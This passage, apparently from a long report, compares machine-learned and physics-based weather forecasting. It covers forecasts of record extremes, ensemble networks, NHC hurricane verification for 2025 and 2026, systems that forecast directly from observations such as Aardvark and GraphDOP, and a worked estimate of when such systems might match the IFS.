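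Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in *Science Advances* in April 2026. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land in 2020. One heatwave can account for thousands of heat records, because each cell and time counts separately.

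Over all weather, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On records alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The networks also forecast too few records, and their underestimates grew almost linearly with how far a value went beyond the old record.

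Zhang and colleagues inferred that the networks behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They described this as "a structural extrapolation problem" and expected networks that produce ensembles to face similar difficulties, because those networks learn from the same data.

Part of this pattern would appear even without a cap, because the test looks only at cases where a record fell. Suppose that on certain days the best possible forecast is a mean of 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the record is 40 °C. A perfect network trained on squared error would predict 38 °C on every one of these days. If the outcomes follow a normal distribution, the forecast looks worse as the selection gets stricter:

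| Days included | Average outcome | Forecast | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 41.1 °C | 38 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 42.7 °C | 38 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 44.6 °C | 38 °C | 6.6 °C |

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes a general version of this argument. The growing underestimate is therefore weak evidence of a cap. Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and checked cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better.

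Selection also doesn't explain why HRES did better. A single physical forecast with the same information would average 38 °C on those days too, since that information wouldn't show which of them would turn out hottest, and its random scatter would make its RMSE larger. Wessel and colleagues argue that the comparison favours HRES because HRES predicts one possible future rather than an average. They found that HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble for more than 80% of heat records. If HRES were just another ensemble member, the share would be close to half, so it must have had some other advantage, perhaps its finer grid or the use of its own analysis as the reference.

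The result for heat and cold records depends on the choice of reference. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice in their main test and scored the networks against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison for two-day forecasts on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. On heat and cold records, all three networks had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES was best when it was ECMWF's analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the networks with either reference, so that part of the original finding is better supported.

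Biegert and colleagues instead measured how much information about extremes each forecast contains. A network that always forecasts 39 °C before a day of 42 °C is still useful if its users learn to correct it. They used the same statistical method to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities, then scored these with a version of the CRPS that counts only values beyond a threshold. GraphCast and FuXi did better than HRES in most cases, even at record thresholds. However, they fitted the correction to the same year they scored, so the result shows what users could have achieved with hindsight.

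### Ensembles and record extremes

In October 2026 two studies tested the expectation that ensemble networks would have the same trouble with records. Wessel and colleagues looked at heat records over land in 2022 and checked the results against 5,778 weather stations:

| Measure | ECMWF's ensemble | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | – | 21% | 24% |
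| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score at stations, 3 and 3.5 days ahead | – | 7% and 16% | 10% and 19% |
| Station records hotter than every member | 62–63% | 50–52% | 50–52% |

The station results are the most convincing, because neither network trained directly on those measurements. About half of the station records were hotter than anything in the networks' ensembles. The statistical correction again helped ECMWF's ensemble, improving its Brier score for station records by 14%. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the networks lost most of their advantage, and the physical ensemble was better at some lead times. ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis often differ on which cases are records. In 2022, ERA5 had about 623,000 record cases and the analysis had 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both.

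Wessel and colleagues counted records from 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, so some of those records may not have been new to it. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting records up to 2021. They tested four ensemble networks, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, using ERA5 as the reference and the CRPS for values beyond the record. Two days ahead, the networks beat ECMWF's ensemble by 18 to 34% on heat and 34 to 41% on cold. At ten days, the lead shrank to 2 to 10% on heat and 9 to 17% on cold. On wind, three networks were ahead by 16 to 19% at two days, but the small GenCast was 29% behind.

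The lead on heat grew to more than 55% for values far beyond the old records. This is weak evidence against a cap, because only 28 cases, each a single grid cell at a single time, went that far. The physical ensemble also forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so the networks gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On ordinary heat records, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from times when no record was broken. When one was broken, its forecasts were slightly worse than ECMWF's. For extreme cold, by contrast, all four networks did better when the extremes occurred.

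Avoiding false alarms is part of good forecasting, but it isn't evidence that a network can extrapolate. Together, the two studies give good reason to doubt that networks are generally worse than physical models at forecasting local temperature records. They provide much less evidence about events unlike anything in the global training data, where the cyclone experiment found a clear failure.

### The two views as predictions

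ECMWF's statement of June 2023 comes close to a testable prediction, because it named a cause and a remedy. GenCast's results confirmed much of it within six months. The prediction was less accurate for cyclone winds. ECMWF staff had also attributed the weak winds in forecasts to training on RMSE, but the forecast winds remained too weak after the objective changed, probably because of the training data.

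There seems to be no equally plain statement from 2023 that the weakness was fundamental. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Linus Magnusson of ECMWF as one of those that left open whether the networks' skill would extend to unprecedented weather. Magnusson was also one of the five people who signed the June statement. The two positions are compatible because the statement was about weak intensities in general, not events outside the training data.

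The stronger claims came later, in 2026. In May, Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. In October, Beucler and colleagues still wrote of a "fundamental limitation", although they said only that networks *can* do worse on unprecedented extremes. According to Physics World, Zhang's group is now testing ensemble networks itself.

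Researchers could have separated the two explanations in 2023 by testing the networks on extremes from their own training years. A network that fails only because an event is new should forecast those extremes well, but one that blurs will underestimate them too. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) ran this test on American heatwaves and found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast temperatures that were too low in both training and test years. The test would have been very cheap in 2023, because the trained Pangu-Weather network was already public and each forecast cost less than a cent.

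The cyclone experiment was also possible by then. Training each FourCastNet took about 1,000 processor-hours, so 25 networks would have taken roughly 25,000, little more than GraphCast's training. The experiment used a network that makes single forecasts, so it doesn't show whether training on the CRPS or by diffusion would help with storms stronger than any in the training data. Wessel and colleagues suggest more experiments in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the networks.

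## Hurricane forecasts and the US National Hurricane Center

The networks' underestimates of cyclone winds matter most to the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), the part of the National Weather Service that forecasts tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Every six hours during a storm, the NHC forecasts its track (where its centre will be) and intensity (its highest sustained wind) up to five days ahead. After each season, the NHC scores its own forecasts and those of the models it consults.

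### Why intensity is harder than track

A cyclone moves with the large air currents around it. A coarse grid can represent these currents, and neural networks forecast them well. Intensity depends much more on the storm's compact inner core. Warm ocean water supplies the storm's energy, but the storm also stirs up colder water from below, which reduces that supply. Changes in wind with height can also weaken the storm by bringing in dry air.

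ERA5's grid cells are about 30 km wide, too coarse to show this core properly. As a made-up example, suppose winds of 120 knots (220 km/h) fill a third of a cell and winds of 75 knots fill the rest. The cell's average would be 90 knots, so a network that reproduced that average perfectly would still underestimate the storm's strongest wind by 30 knots.

ECMWF's 2023 tests of Pangu-Weather had already shown this difference between track and wind forecasts. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks as well as the IFS did, and slightly better after two days, which ECMWF attributed mainly to better predictions of how far a storm would move along its path. But it forecast far too weak winds for Cyclone Freddy, which ECMWF's staff attributed to its training rather than a fundamental limit.

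The problem persisted for at least two more years. In 2025, ECMWF listed cyclone tracks among AIFS Single's most notable improvements over the IFS, but reported that the network significantly underestimated intensity. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winds it forecast for that year's storms were almost 29 knots too low on average. In cases of rapid intensification (when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours), its typical error was around 70 knots, roughly the difference between the weakest hurricane and a Category 5.

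ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* supports the view that training caused much of this. It compared networks with different final rounds of training. A network trained on chains of forecast steps, as the operational AIFS is, predicted tracks accurately but made winds much too weak. A network given the same fine-tuning without the chains kept most of the improvement in tracks, and its intensity forecasts were comparable to the IFS's, and better beyond 36 hours. But the IFS is easy to match on intensity, because it has very little skill at forecasting it.

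### Training on storm records

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on IBTrACS, an archive of expert estimates of the position and strength of nearly 5,000 past storms. The model predicts each cyclone's track, strongest wind and wind structure along with the global weather. In the example above, it could learn from the archive that a storm with a 90-knot average in one cell usually has winds of about 120 knots somewhere inside it.

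The model is the same type of ensemble as WeatherNext 2, and one 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's processors. Google ran 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. A larger ensemble is more likely to include rare outcomes. If a storm has a 1% chance of strengthening suddenly, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 forecasts will show it, while about ten of 1,000 should.

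Specialists had thought accurate intensity forecasts depended mainly on a very fine grid. This model's grid is 28 km, which Google describes as 100 times coarser than that of traditional models, presumably measured by the number of cells per unit area. A smaller version with a 111 km grid also did well. Google says this surprised scientists and that nobody fully understands why it works. Specialists in 2020 had similarly overestimated how much detail a network would need to compete with the IFS.

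ECMWF's later work with the University of Cambridge shows that even an ordinary AIFS forecast contains much of the necessary information. Maier-Gerber and colleagues left AIFS as it was and trained a second system to predict its intensity errors. This system combines decision trees, which use figures such as the forecast track and wind, with a convolutional network that examines the atmosphere around the storm. They trained it on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those of 2025:

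| Measure, 2025 storms | AIFS | AIFS with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average wind bias | Almost −29 knots | About −2 knots |
| Typical error in rapid intensification | About 70 knots | About 23 knots |

The corrected forecasts had an average wind error of around 11 knots, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's model. ECMWF's staff were therefore right in 2023 that the weakness was not fundamental, although the correction was learned from recorded intensities, without the generative models they had suggested. But all the systems still underestimated the peaks of some rapidly strengthening storms, and the experiment that withheld strong cyclones from training suggests that a network needs examples of such storms.

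### The 2025 season

Google began releasing the model's forecasts on its public website, Weather Lab, in June 2025, according to Gizmodo, and the NHC started using AI models in its operations late that month. Hurricane Erin in August was the first major test. The Miami television station Local 10 reported in *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) that Google's model had the best track and intensity forecasts for the first three days. In early October, Fortune (2025) still called the model "largely untested" on hurricanes in real time.

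The official scores came out in March 2026. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, compared each forecast with the NHC's final reconstruction of the storm. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km), and intensity error is the difference in wind speed, in knots. The table gives average errors three and five days ahead:

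| Forecast | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official | 81 / 169 | 53 / 112 | 14.6 / 20.4 | 10.5 / 14.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 67 / 173 | 45 / 87 | 14.6 / 21.9 | 12.9 / 16.7 |
| HCCA, a weighted blend of models | 87 / 162 | 57 / 121 | 17.7 / 21.3 | 11.3 / 14.1 |
| IFS | 103 / 175 | 71 / 136 | 29.6 / 35.3 | 20.3 / 26.0 |
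| GFS | 129 / 362 | 78 / 159 | 25.8 / 32.2 | 17.1 / 18.5 |
| No-skill baseline | 294 / 429 | 231 / 404 | 31.0 / 37.3 | 19.3 / 24.3 |

The baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and that of past storms. The physics-based IFS's three-day intensity forecasts had an error about 5% smaller than the baseline's in the Atlantic (29.6 against 31.0) and 5% larger in the eastern Pacific. The error of Google's model was 53% smaller than the baseline's in the Atlantic and 33% smaller in the eastern Pacific. The IFS was hardly better on intensity than ECMWF's network, which Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) called a "total flop" on intensity in 2025.

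Google's lead on tracks was large. Its three-day Atlantic error, 66.5 nautical miles, was close to the IFS's two-day error of 65.2. This agrees with the paper that Google and its partners published in *Nature* in August 2026, which tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. The paper's main result, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report, was that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain that would usually take about a decade.

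The official forecasts were harder to beat. Google's three-day track forecasts were about 9 hours ahead of the NHC's in the Atlantic and 15 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific, based on interpolation between lead times. By day five, Google no longer had a lead in the Atlantic, even over the IFS. The NHC's intensity forecasts were about as good as Google's in the Atlantic and better in the eastern Pacific, where specialised physics-based hurricane models also did better than Google's from day three on.

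These averages come from few storms. The Atlantic comparison has 103 forecasts at three days and 59 at five, and many of them are for the same storm a few hours apart. Google's model also missed the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. Google lists John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who co-wrote the verification, as co-authors of the *Nature* paper. This overlap is a reason to want outside checks, although the scoring method is older than the model and leaves little room for judgement.

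The official forecasts don't yet show a clear benefit from AI. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reported record Atlantic track accuracy at every lead time in 2024, a year before the NHC used AI models in its operations. In 2025 the NHC set no Atlantic track records, and its intensity errors there were above the five-year average at every lead time. The storms' intensity was much harder to predict than usual, so the larger errors don't show that AI made the forecasts worse. The NHC did set track records in the eastern Pacific, but storms there were easier to predict than normal.

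### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa, a Category 5 hurricane, struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. According to NOAA, the NHC predicted five days before landfall that the storm would strengthen rapidly to Category 4. Four days before landfall, it forecast a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a track error of 11 nautical miles (about 20 km). The NHC's average five-day track error for Melissa was about half its 2020–2024 average. Google's model had the most accurate track forecasts of any individual model, comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast.

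Google says its model helped the NHC predict Melissa's rapid strengthening and landfall. The track scores make this plausible, but they can't show how much the official forecast depended on the model, because the forecasters had other sources and could have reached a similar forecast without it. According to KION, a Google DeepMind representative warned against judging the model by one storm. The model had the best average performance that season, but its performance varied between storms.

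### The 2026 season

Google's model continued to forecast hurricane tracks well in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported scores through 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's track errors were smaller than those of the official forecasts and all the other public models compared, by up to 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate. The comparison did not include the IFS or AIFS.

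The NHC added Google's model to some of its blends in 2026, so HCCA may have benefited from it. HCCA's success on intensity is therefore not necessarily evidence against Google's model.

The 30% lead also doesn't reflect everything the NHC aims for. Its forecasters prefer to shift a track gradually, even at some loss of accuracy, because evacuations are hard to organize around a forecast that changes direction every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi in September, Google's model had the lowest average track error, but its early forecasts jumped back and forth while the official track moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Franklin is another co-author of the *Nature* paper.

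Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, hit Destin, Florida, on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes how the company HurriLab compared forecasts of the storm's track, using a score similar to the CRPS but for positions on a map. Google's ensembles were best, followed by ECMWF's AIFS ENS and NOAA's AIGEFS. ECMWF's and NOAA's physics-based ensembles did much worse, and put the landfall too far west and at least a day late. However, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that Google's model predicted intensity less accurately than the NHC's blended forecast.

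Official scores for the full 2026 season are not yet available. The 2025 scores came out at the end of March, so the 2026 scores will probably appear in spring 2027. In mid-October, Google's track forecasts were still ahead of the official ones in preliminary scores for both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The Atlantic evidence is limited, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms there. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 in the eastern Pacific, including ten hurricanes.

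### Why the NHC could adopt it within a season

New hurricane models usually take years to refine. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that forecasters were not used to a new model becoming the best so quickly. NHC forecasters could use Google's model immediately because they already compare many models before deciding on a forecast. They could look at its track beside the others, give it little weight at first, and rely on it more as its scores came in, without switching off any other model.

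A new model can improve a blend even if it is worse than the blend. Suppose the existing blend has a typical error of σ₁, the new model has a typical error of σ₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. With the best choice of weights, and no systematic bias in either forecast, the combined error is

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}=\sigma_1\sigma_2\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}}$$

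Suppose the blend's error is 100 km, the new model's is 110 km and the correlation between their errors is 0.6 (invented figures). The best weight for the new model is then 38%, which gives a combined error of about 93 km. Replacing the blend with the new model would increase the error by 10%.

Nobody knows exactly how much weight to give a new model in a blend. HCCA weights models by their past performance, which may be why the NHC waited until 2026 to add Google's model to its blends. During the Google model's first season, forecasters had to judge for themselves how much to trust it.

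A production system has to meet stricter requirements than a model that hurricane forecasters consult. AIFS supplies rain, temperature, wind and many other variables to users around the world, some of whom feed them directly into their own software. ECMWF ran it for 16 months before guaranteeing it as a service. A hurricane forecaster needs only a few positions and wind speeds from a model, and can do without them if a run is late. Cangialosi and colleagues note that some AI models were not consistently available on time in 2025, which neither ECMWF nor NOAA would accept in an operational system.

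Forecasters also check the model for mistakes. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their forecasts from one run to the next, and that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. An automatic system would pass a sudden change straight to users.

Earlier cooperation also partly explains the NHC's speed. According to Michigan Public (2025), Google's engineers worked closely with scientists from the NHC and Colorado State University to develop the model, so the NHC knew about it before the public did. But the NHC was not especially quick to adopt AI in general. It began using AI models operationally 31 months after the Pangu-Weather preprint, compared with 27 months for ECMWF's AIFS Single. Part of that wait was probably because the networks forecast winds that were too weak, although their track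 forecasts could have been useful earlier.

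## Forecasting straight from observations: a contest not yet decided

Google's hurricane model starts each forecast from a physics-based analysis, as do the global machine-learned models at ECMWF and NOAA. All operational weather forecasting still relies on data assimilation, according to *Annual Seminar 2026* (2026), ECMWF's announcement of a September course for scientists.

Several groups are trying to build networks that forecast without an analysis. Nobody knows yet whether these will match the IFS, so there is still time to record predictions before the outcome is known.

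### What the networks still take from physical models

A network depends on a physical model in training and in daily use. ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5 and its own operational analyses, as *AIFS* explains, and the IFS helped produce both. Each forecast also needs a new analysis, which 4D-Var cannot make without running the IFS, so ECMWF could not switch off the IFS and keep AIFS. An ECMWF slide calls this "a hard dependency on 4D-Var".

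Machine learning has therefore replaced only part of the old method. Networks have overtaken physical models at calculating tomorrow's weather from today's, but not at estimating today's weather. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes the current networks as "essentially reanalysis emulators rather than standalone forecasting systems". This is right about their dependence on reanalysis but understates their skill, since Pangu-Weather forecast better than the version of the IFS used to produce its training data.

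The dependence also limits accuracy. *WeatherNext 3* lists three problems:

- Analyses have known biases, especially in rain and surface temperature, and networks trained on them inherit these.
- New global analyses come only every six hours and take time to produce, so the latest one is always 6 to 12 hours old.
- Data assimilation makes only indirect use of some observations, such as those from geostationary satellites, and loses information in the process.

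WeatherNext 3 partly avoids the delay by using satellite images along with the analysis. At 14:00 UTC, its newest image is from 13:00, but the newest analysis is for 06:00. Google covers part of the gap with a two-hour HRES forecast, so the network relies on the physical model for that as well.

Better starting states could improve forecasts a great deal. According to the same ECMWF slides, George Craig estimated at a 2025 workshop that better models could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and better starting states by four or five. The older estimate that Rasp and colleagues quoted was about two and a half days for each.

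So far, though, neural networks have been much worse than 4D-Var at estimating the starting state. *FuXiWeather2* reports that in recent tests the best neural analyses had errors about as large as those of a 36-hour operational forecast, so a forecast from such an analysis begins roughly a day and a half behind one from 4D-Var. The machine-learned models' lead over the IFS, about a third of a day in 2025, would offset less than a quarter of that gap.

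### Aardvark Weather

*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) presented Aardvark Weather, a system that produces global and local forecasts from observations. Most of the team worked at the University of Cambridge, and Chantry of ECMWF was a co-author.

Aardvark has three parts. The encoder turns observations from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons into a map of the atmosphere on a 1.5° grid. The processor predicts what the map will look like 24 hours later and repeats this step for longer forecasts. The decoder turns the maps into forecasts of temperature and wind at individual weather stations.

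Aardvark needs no physics-based analysis once it is in use, but its training depended on ERA5, which was produced with a physics-based system. Many instruments have short records, and the team's satellite data began only in 2007. The researchers therefore first trained the encoder to reproduce ERA5's maps from observations, and the processor to predict a later ERA5 map from an earlier one. They then adjusted the processor to work from the encoder's less accurate maps.

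In a test on data from 2018, Aardvark matched or beat the American GFS at most lead times on seven of eight headline variables, all except Z500. For most variables it came close to HRES without matching it. It used about 8% of the observations that conventional systems receive, and none from after the forecast's start time. However, the test treated ERA5 as the truth, which favours Aardvark because it was trained on ERA5, and Aardvark's longer forecasts were somewhat blurred.

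Aardvark's local forecasts were more impressive. For temperature, it did about as well over the United States as the National Weather Service's final forecasts, which draw on more than 30 models and human forecasters. In West Africa and the Pacific, it beat HRES at every lead time, even after the researchers corrected HRES for each station's usual errors.

The whole system is a single chain of networks, so the team could also tune all of it for one purpose. Tuning it for next-day temperature reduced the error by 6% in Europe and 3% in the United States. A full forecast takes about one second on four graphics processors.

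Like Huawei's researchers, Allen and colleagues replied to Schultz and colleagues, writing that the necessary breakthroughs were "happening earlier than expected". Their reply answers Schultz and colleagues more directly than Huawei's, because Aardvark covers the whole chain from observations to forecast. But Aardvark had mostly caught up with the GFS, not with the IFS.

### GraphDOP and learning without ERA5

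ECMWF's researchers wanted to remove ERA5 from the training too. They call their approach AI-DOP, for "direct observation prediction", and its first detailed version was GraphDOP. According to *GraphDOP* (2024), the network takes in the observations from one 12-hour period and predicts those of the next. Training minimizes a weighted squared error:

$$L=\sum_j w_j\,(y_j-\hat{y}_j)^2$$

Here $y_j$ is a single measurement, $\hat{y}_j$ is the network's prediction for the same instrument, place and time, and $w_j$ is the weight given to that kind of measurement. Places without observations don't enter the sum. The weights are hard to choose. Many of the satellite channels in the first version mainly measure the stratosphere, so the lower atmosphere, where most weather happens, received too little weight.

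The network can still produce complete maps because different instruments observe the same weather. Satellites measure radiation everywhere, while balloons measure wind in relatively few places. Where the two overlap, the network can learn which patterns of radiation go with which winds. It can then predict what a balloon would measure over the middle of the Pacific. Its maps of high-altitude wind there showed realistic jet streams, even though it had received very few direct measurements.

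This approach also lets one network learn about the ocean, ice and air together. When Arctic sea ice grew quickly in October 2022, GraphDOP predicted much of the change in the satellite signal ten days ahead without a separate ice model.

The first version still used ERA5 to screen out badly wrong readings from some conventional instruments, although its developers expected to drop this step later.

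ECMWF's scores have improved since then:

| System | Test period | Upper-air forecasts | Forecasts near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDOP, December 2024 | January 2023; winter 2022–23 near the ground | Better than climatology until about day five | Temperature error 15% below the IFS's at day one; mixed results from day three |
| GraphDOP, winter 2025/26 | June 2022 | Outside the tropics, level with the IFS for 24 to 36 hours, then behind | Ahead on temperature until day four and on wind until day ten |
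| AIFS-DOP, 2026 | One year in 2021–22 | Competitive with the IFS of the time on several measures, especially in the tropics | Also competitive on several measures |

The 15% lead in the first row overstates GraphDOP's advantage over the IFS. GraphDOP had about five more hours of observations, and ordinary statistical correction reduces the IFS's temperature errors at weather stations by 10 to 15%. GraphDOP's developers acknowledged that its medium-range skill was "not yet close to matching" the best physics-based systems.

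The second row comes from *AI-DOP*, for which Boucher, Alexe and colleagues added observations and split each 12-hour prediction into three-hour steps. They compared GraphDOP with the IFS at the same resolution and scored both against measurements, which is fairer than using either system's own analysis. But the comparison covered only one summer month. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, and the researchers believe this was partly because it lacked observations of snow.

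### The results of 2026

AIFS-DOP, a version of AIFS trained on observations, provides the strongest evidence so far. In *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones*, Rivera (2026), who worked for many years at Spain's weather service, calls its results a notable advance but points out that they do not show it matches today's IFS. At the usual rate of one day of forecast skill per decade, the IFS has gained nearly half a day since 2022, and possibly more, because the 2024 upgrade was unusually large.

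ECMWF also used AIFS-DOP to reconstruct the weather of 1981 to 2022 on a grid of about 112 km, which took one working day. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that the reconstruction's errors in upper-level wind were close to ERA5's at the same resolution. The reconstructed air was too humid in dry regions such as the poles, and hurricanes were too weak. ECMWF expects ERA5 and ERA6 to remain the basis for training, though such reconstructions could one day replace ERA5 as training data if they improve.

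ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the latest step, a live trial of a prototype that makes forecasts every day on grids of about 100 km and 30 km, within minutes of new observations arriving. The prototype processes 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks, whereas GraphDOP used only 12 hours, which its developers considered a key limitation. The prototype still uses only some of the available observations.

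According to Rivera, the prototype forecast the structure and winds of Storm Boelo well three days ahead in October, though he notes that one storm cannot replace systematic testing. In the same trial, some buoys reported pressures that were much too low, which produced small false storms on the maps. ECMWF's team removed them by comparing new observations with the network's own previous forecast and rejecting the ones that disagreed too much, a machine-learned version of a step in conventional data assimilation.

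### What specialists expect now

In 2025 ECMWF called a fully machine-learned forecasting chain "likely" in the future. It did not say whether the existing prototypes were at the same stage as Keisler's model in 2022, promising but not yet the best, or whether machine learning would fail to surpass physics-based assimilation. It expected to find out "in the coming years".

ECMWF's researchers have also planned for the possibility that AI-DOP will fall short. One of their slides lists the benefits "if AI-DOP works as well as we expect it to", and hybrids as the fallback if it doesn't, such as AIFS with added observations, which were already showing promise. Elsewhere, ECMWF calls AI-DOP only "one possibility" for a system based purely on machine learning.

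Other groups are divided between the two routes. NOAA has funded a network that forecasts directly from observations, and *OCELOT* (2026) cites GraphDOP as one of its inspirations. FuXiWeather2 learns from both observations and reanalysis, and Google adds observations to a network that still uses analyses. Google's experience suggests why combining the two kinds of data is attractive. WeatherNext 3's temperature forecasts had strong biases in regions with few weather stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Google greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour, with values taken from ERA5 and HRES.

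As in 2020 and 2021, the specialists give no dates or probabilities, but they have become more optimistic. ECMWF considered neural-network forecasting a poor investment in 2021 and is now building the end-to-end system itself. Its optimism is better informed than an outsider's, but many of the optimists work on the project.

### A question that someone could grade

A useful forecasting question has to settle in advance the details that the specialists of 2020 left open. One version could be:

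| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a network that learns only from observations match the IFS at five days by 31 December 2028? |
| Metric | RMSE of Z500 against weather balloons in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, no higher than the IFS's over 12 consecutive months |
| Reference system | The operational IFS control forecast, for months after the upgrade of 12 May 2026 |
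| Conditions | No physics-based analysis or reanalysis in training or as input, except to screen out faulty readings; no later observations than the IFS had; test months outside the training data |
| Resolution source | A report published by ECMWF; if there is none by the deadline, the answer is no |

The choice of Z500 matters most. A question about temperature near the ground would be much easier, because GraphDOP already beat the IFS there in forecasts up to four days ahead. Requiring a full year prevents a good June from deciding the result. Forecasts are scored against balloon measurements because scoring them against the IFS's own analysis would favour the IFS.

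**The trend line.** One can start with how long GraphDOP stays level with the IFS on Z500. Suppose this was zero hours in December 2024 (an assumption, since the first version was well behind) and $h$ hours about a year later. At a steady pace, the number of further years needed to reach five days, or 120 hours, is

$$t=\frac{120-h}{h}$$

With $h$ = 30, the middle of the range that Boucher and colleagues reported, the answer is three years, or early 2029. With 36 hours it is spring 2028, and with 24 hours, early 2030. This trend is drawn through two points, one of them assumed, and the extrapolation from 2020 showed how unreliable that can be. The measured point also comes from a summer month and an older IFS, which makes the dates too early. AIFS-DOP's results over a full year suggest faster progress. A reasonable starting estimate is 40%.

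Specialists have named several obstacles. Training on squared error smooths the forecasts, errors grow as the network repeats its steps, and new satellites have no past record to learn from. Researchers are working on the first two, and smoothing does not hurt RMSE. The question's ban on reanalysis is a bigger difficulty, because a hybrid that beat the IFS would not count, and ECMWF may put its effort into hybrids if they work better. These considerations might halve the odds.

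In August 2020, Rasp and Thuerey had good reasons to think that networks would not catch up with physics-based models, yet Huawei's network did so 27 months later. This is a reason to give stated obstacles less weight, because researchers may find a way around them. But it is only one case, and it is well known because the jump happened. The networks of 2022 could also learn from ERA5's complete maps, which are not allowed under the terms of the question, so raising the odds by half seems enough.

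Odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, so the estimate changes as follows:

| Evidence | Effect on the odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | Starting point | 0.67 | 40% |
| Stated obstacles | × 0.5 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Earlier episode | × 1.5 | 0.50 | 33% |

The result of about one in three illustrates the method and is not a measured probability. Both multipliers are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones. For example, if the question allowed ERA5 in training, successors to Aardvark and FuXiWeather2 could also qualify. Without the reduction for obstacles, the estimate would be 50%.

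ECMWF has compared today's prototypes to Keisler's model, which preceded Pangu-Weather by only nine months. This comparison gives another way to check the 33% estimate. Suppose the chance of a yes is 70% if the prototypes are at the same stage as his model was, and 15% if they are not. An estimate of 33% then implies a one in three chance that they are at that stage. Someone who thinks that chance is 60% should answer 48%.

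GraphDOP was further behind the IFS on Z500 than Keisler's model had been. AIFS-DOP looks closer, but it was compared with an older IFS. ECMWF is archiving the prototype's daily forecasts and the observations needed to score them, so by spring 2027 it could compare a whole winter of forecasts with those of the current IFS. The estimate should rise well above one in three if the prototype stays level with the IFS on Z500 for three days in winter, and should fall if it drops behind after the first day, as GraphDOP did in an easier month.

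## How expert forecasts of AI fared in other fields

The weather specialists of 2020 and 2021 gave no probabilities, so their predictions show which way they erred but not by how much. Forecasters gave dates and probabilities for some other AI questions, and enough of the outcomes are now clear to check whether specialists usually underestimate AI progress.

### The 2022 tournament

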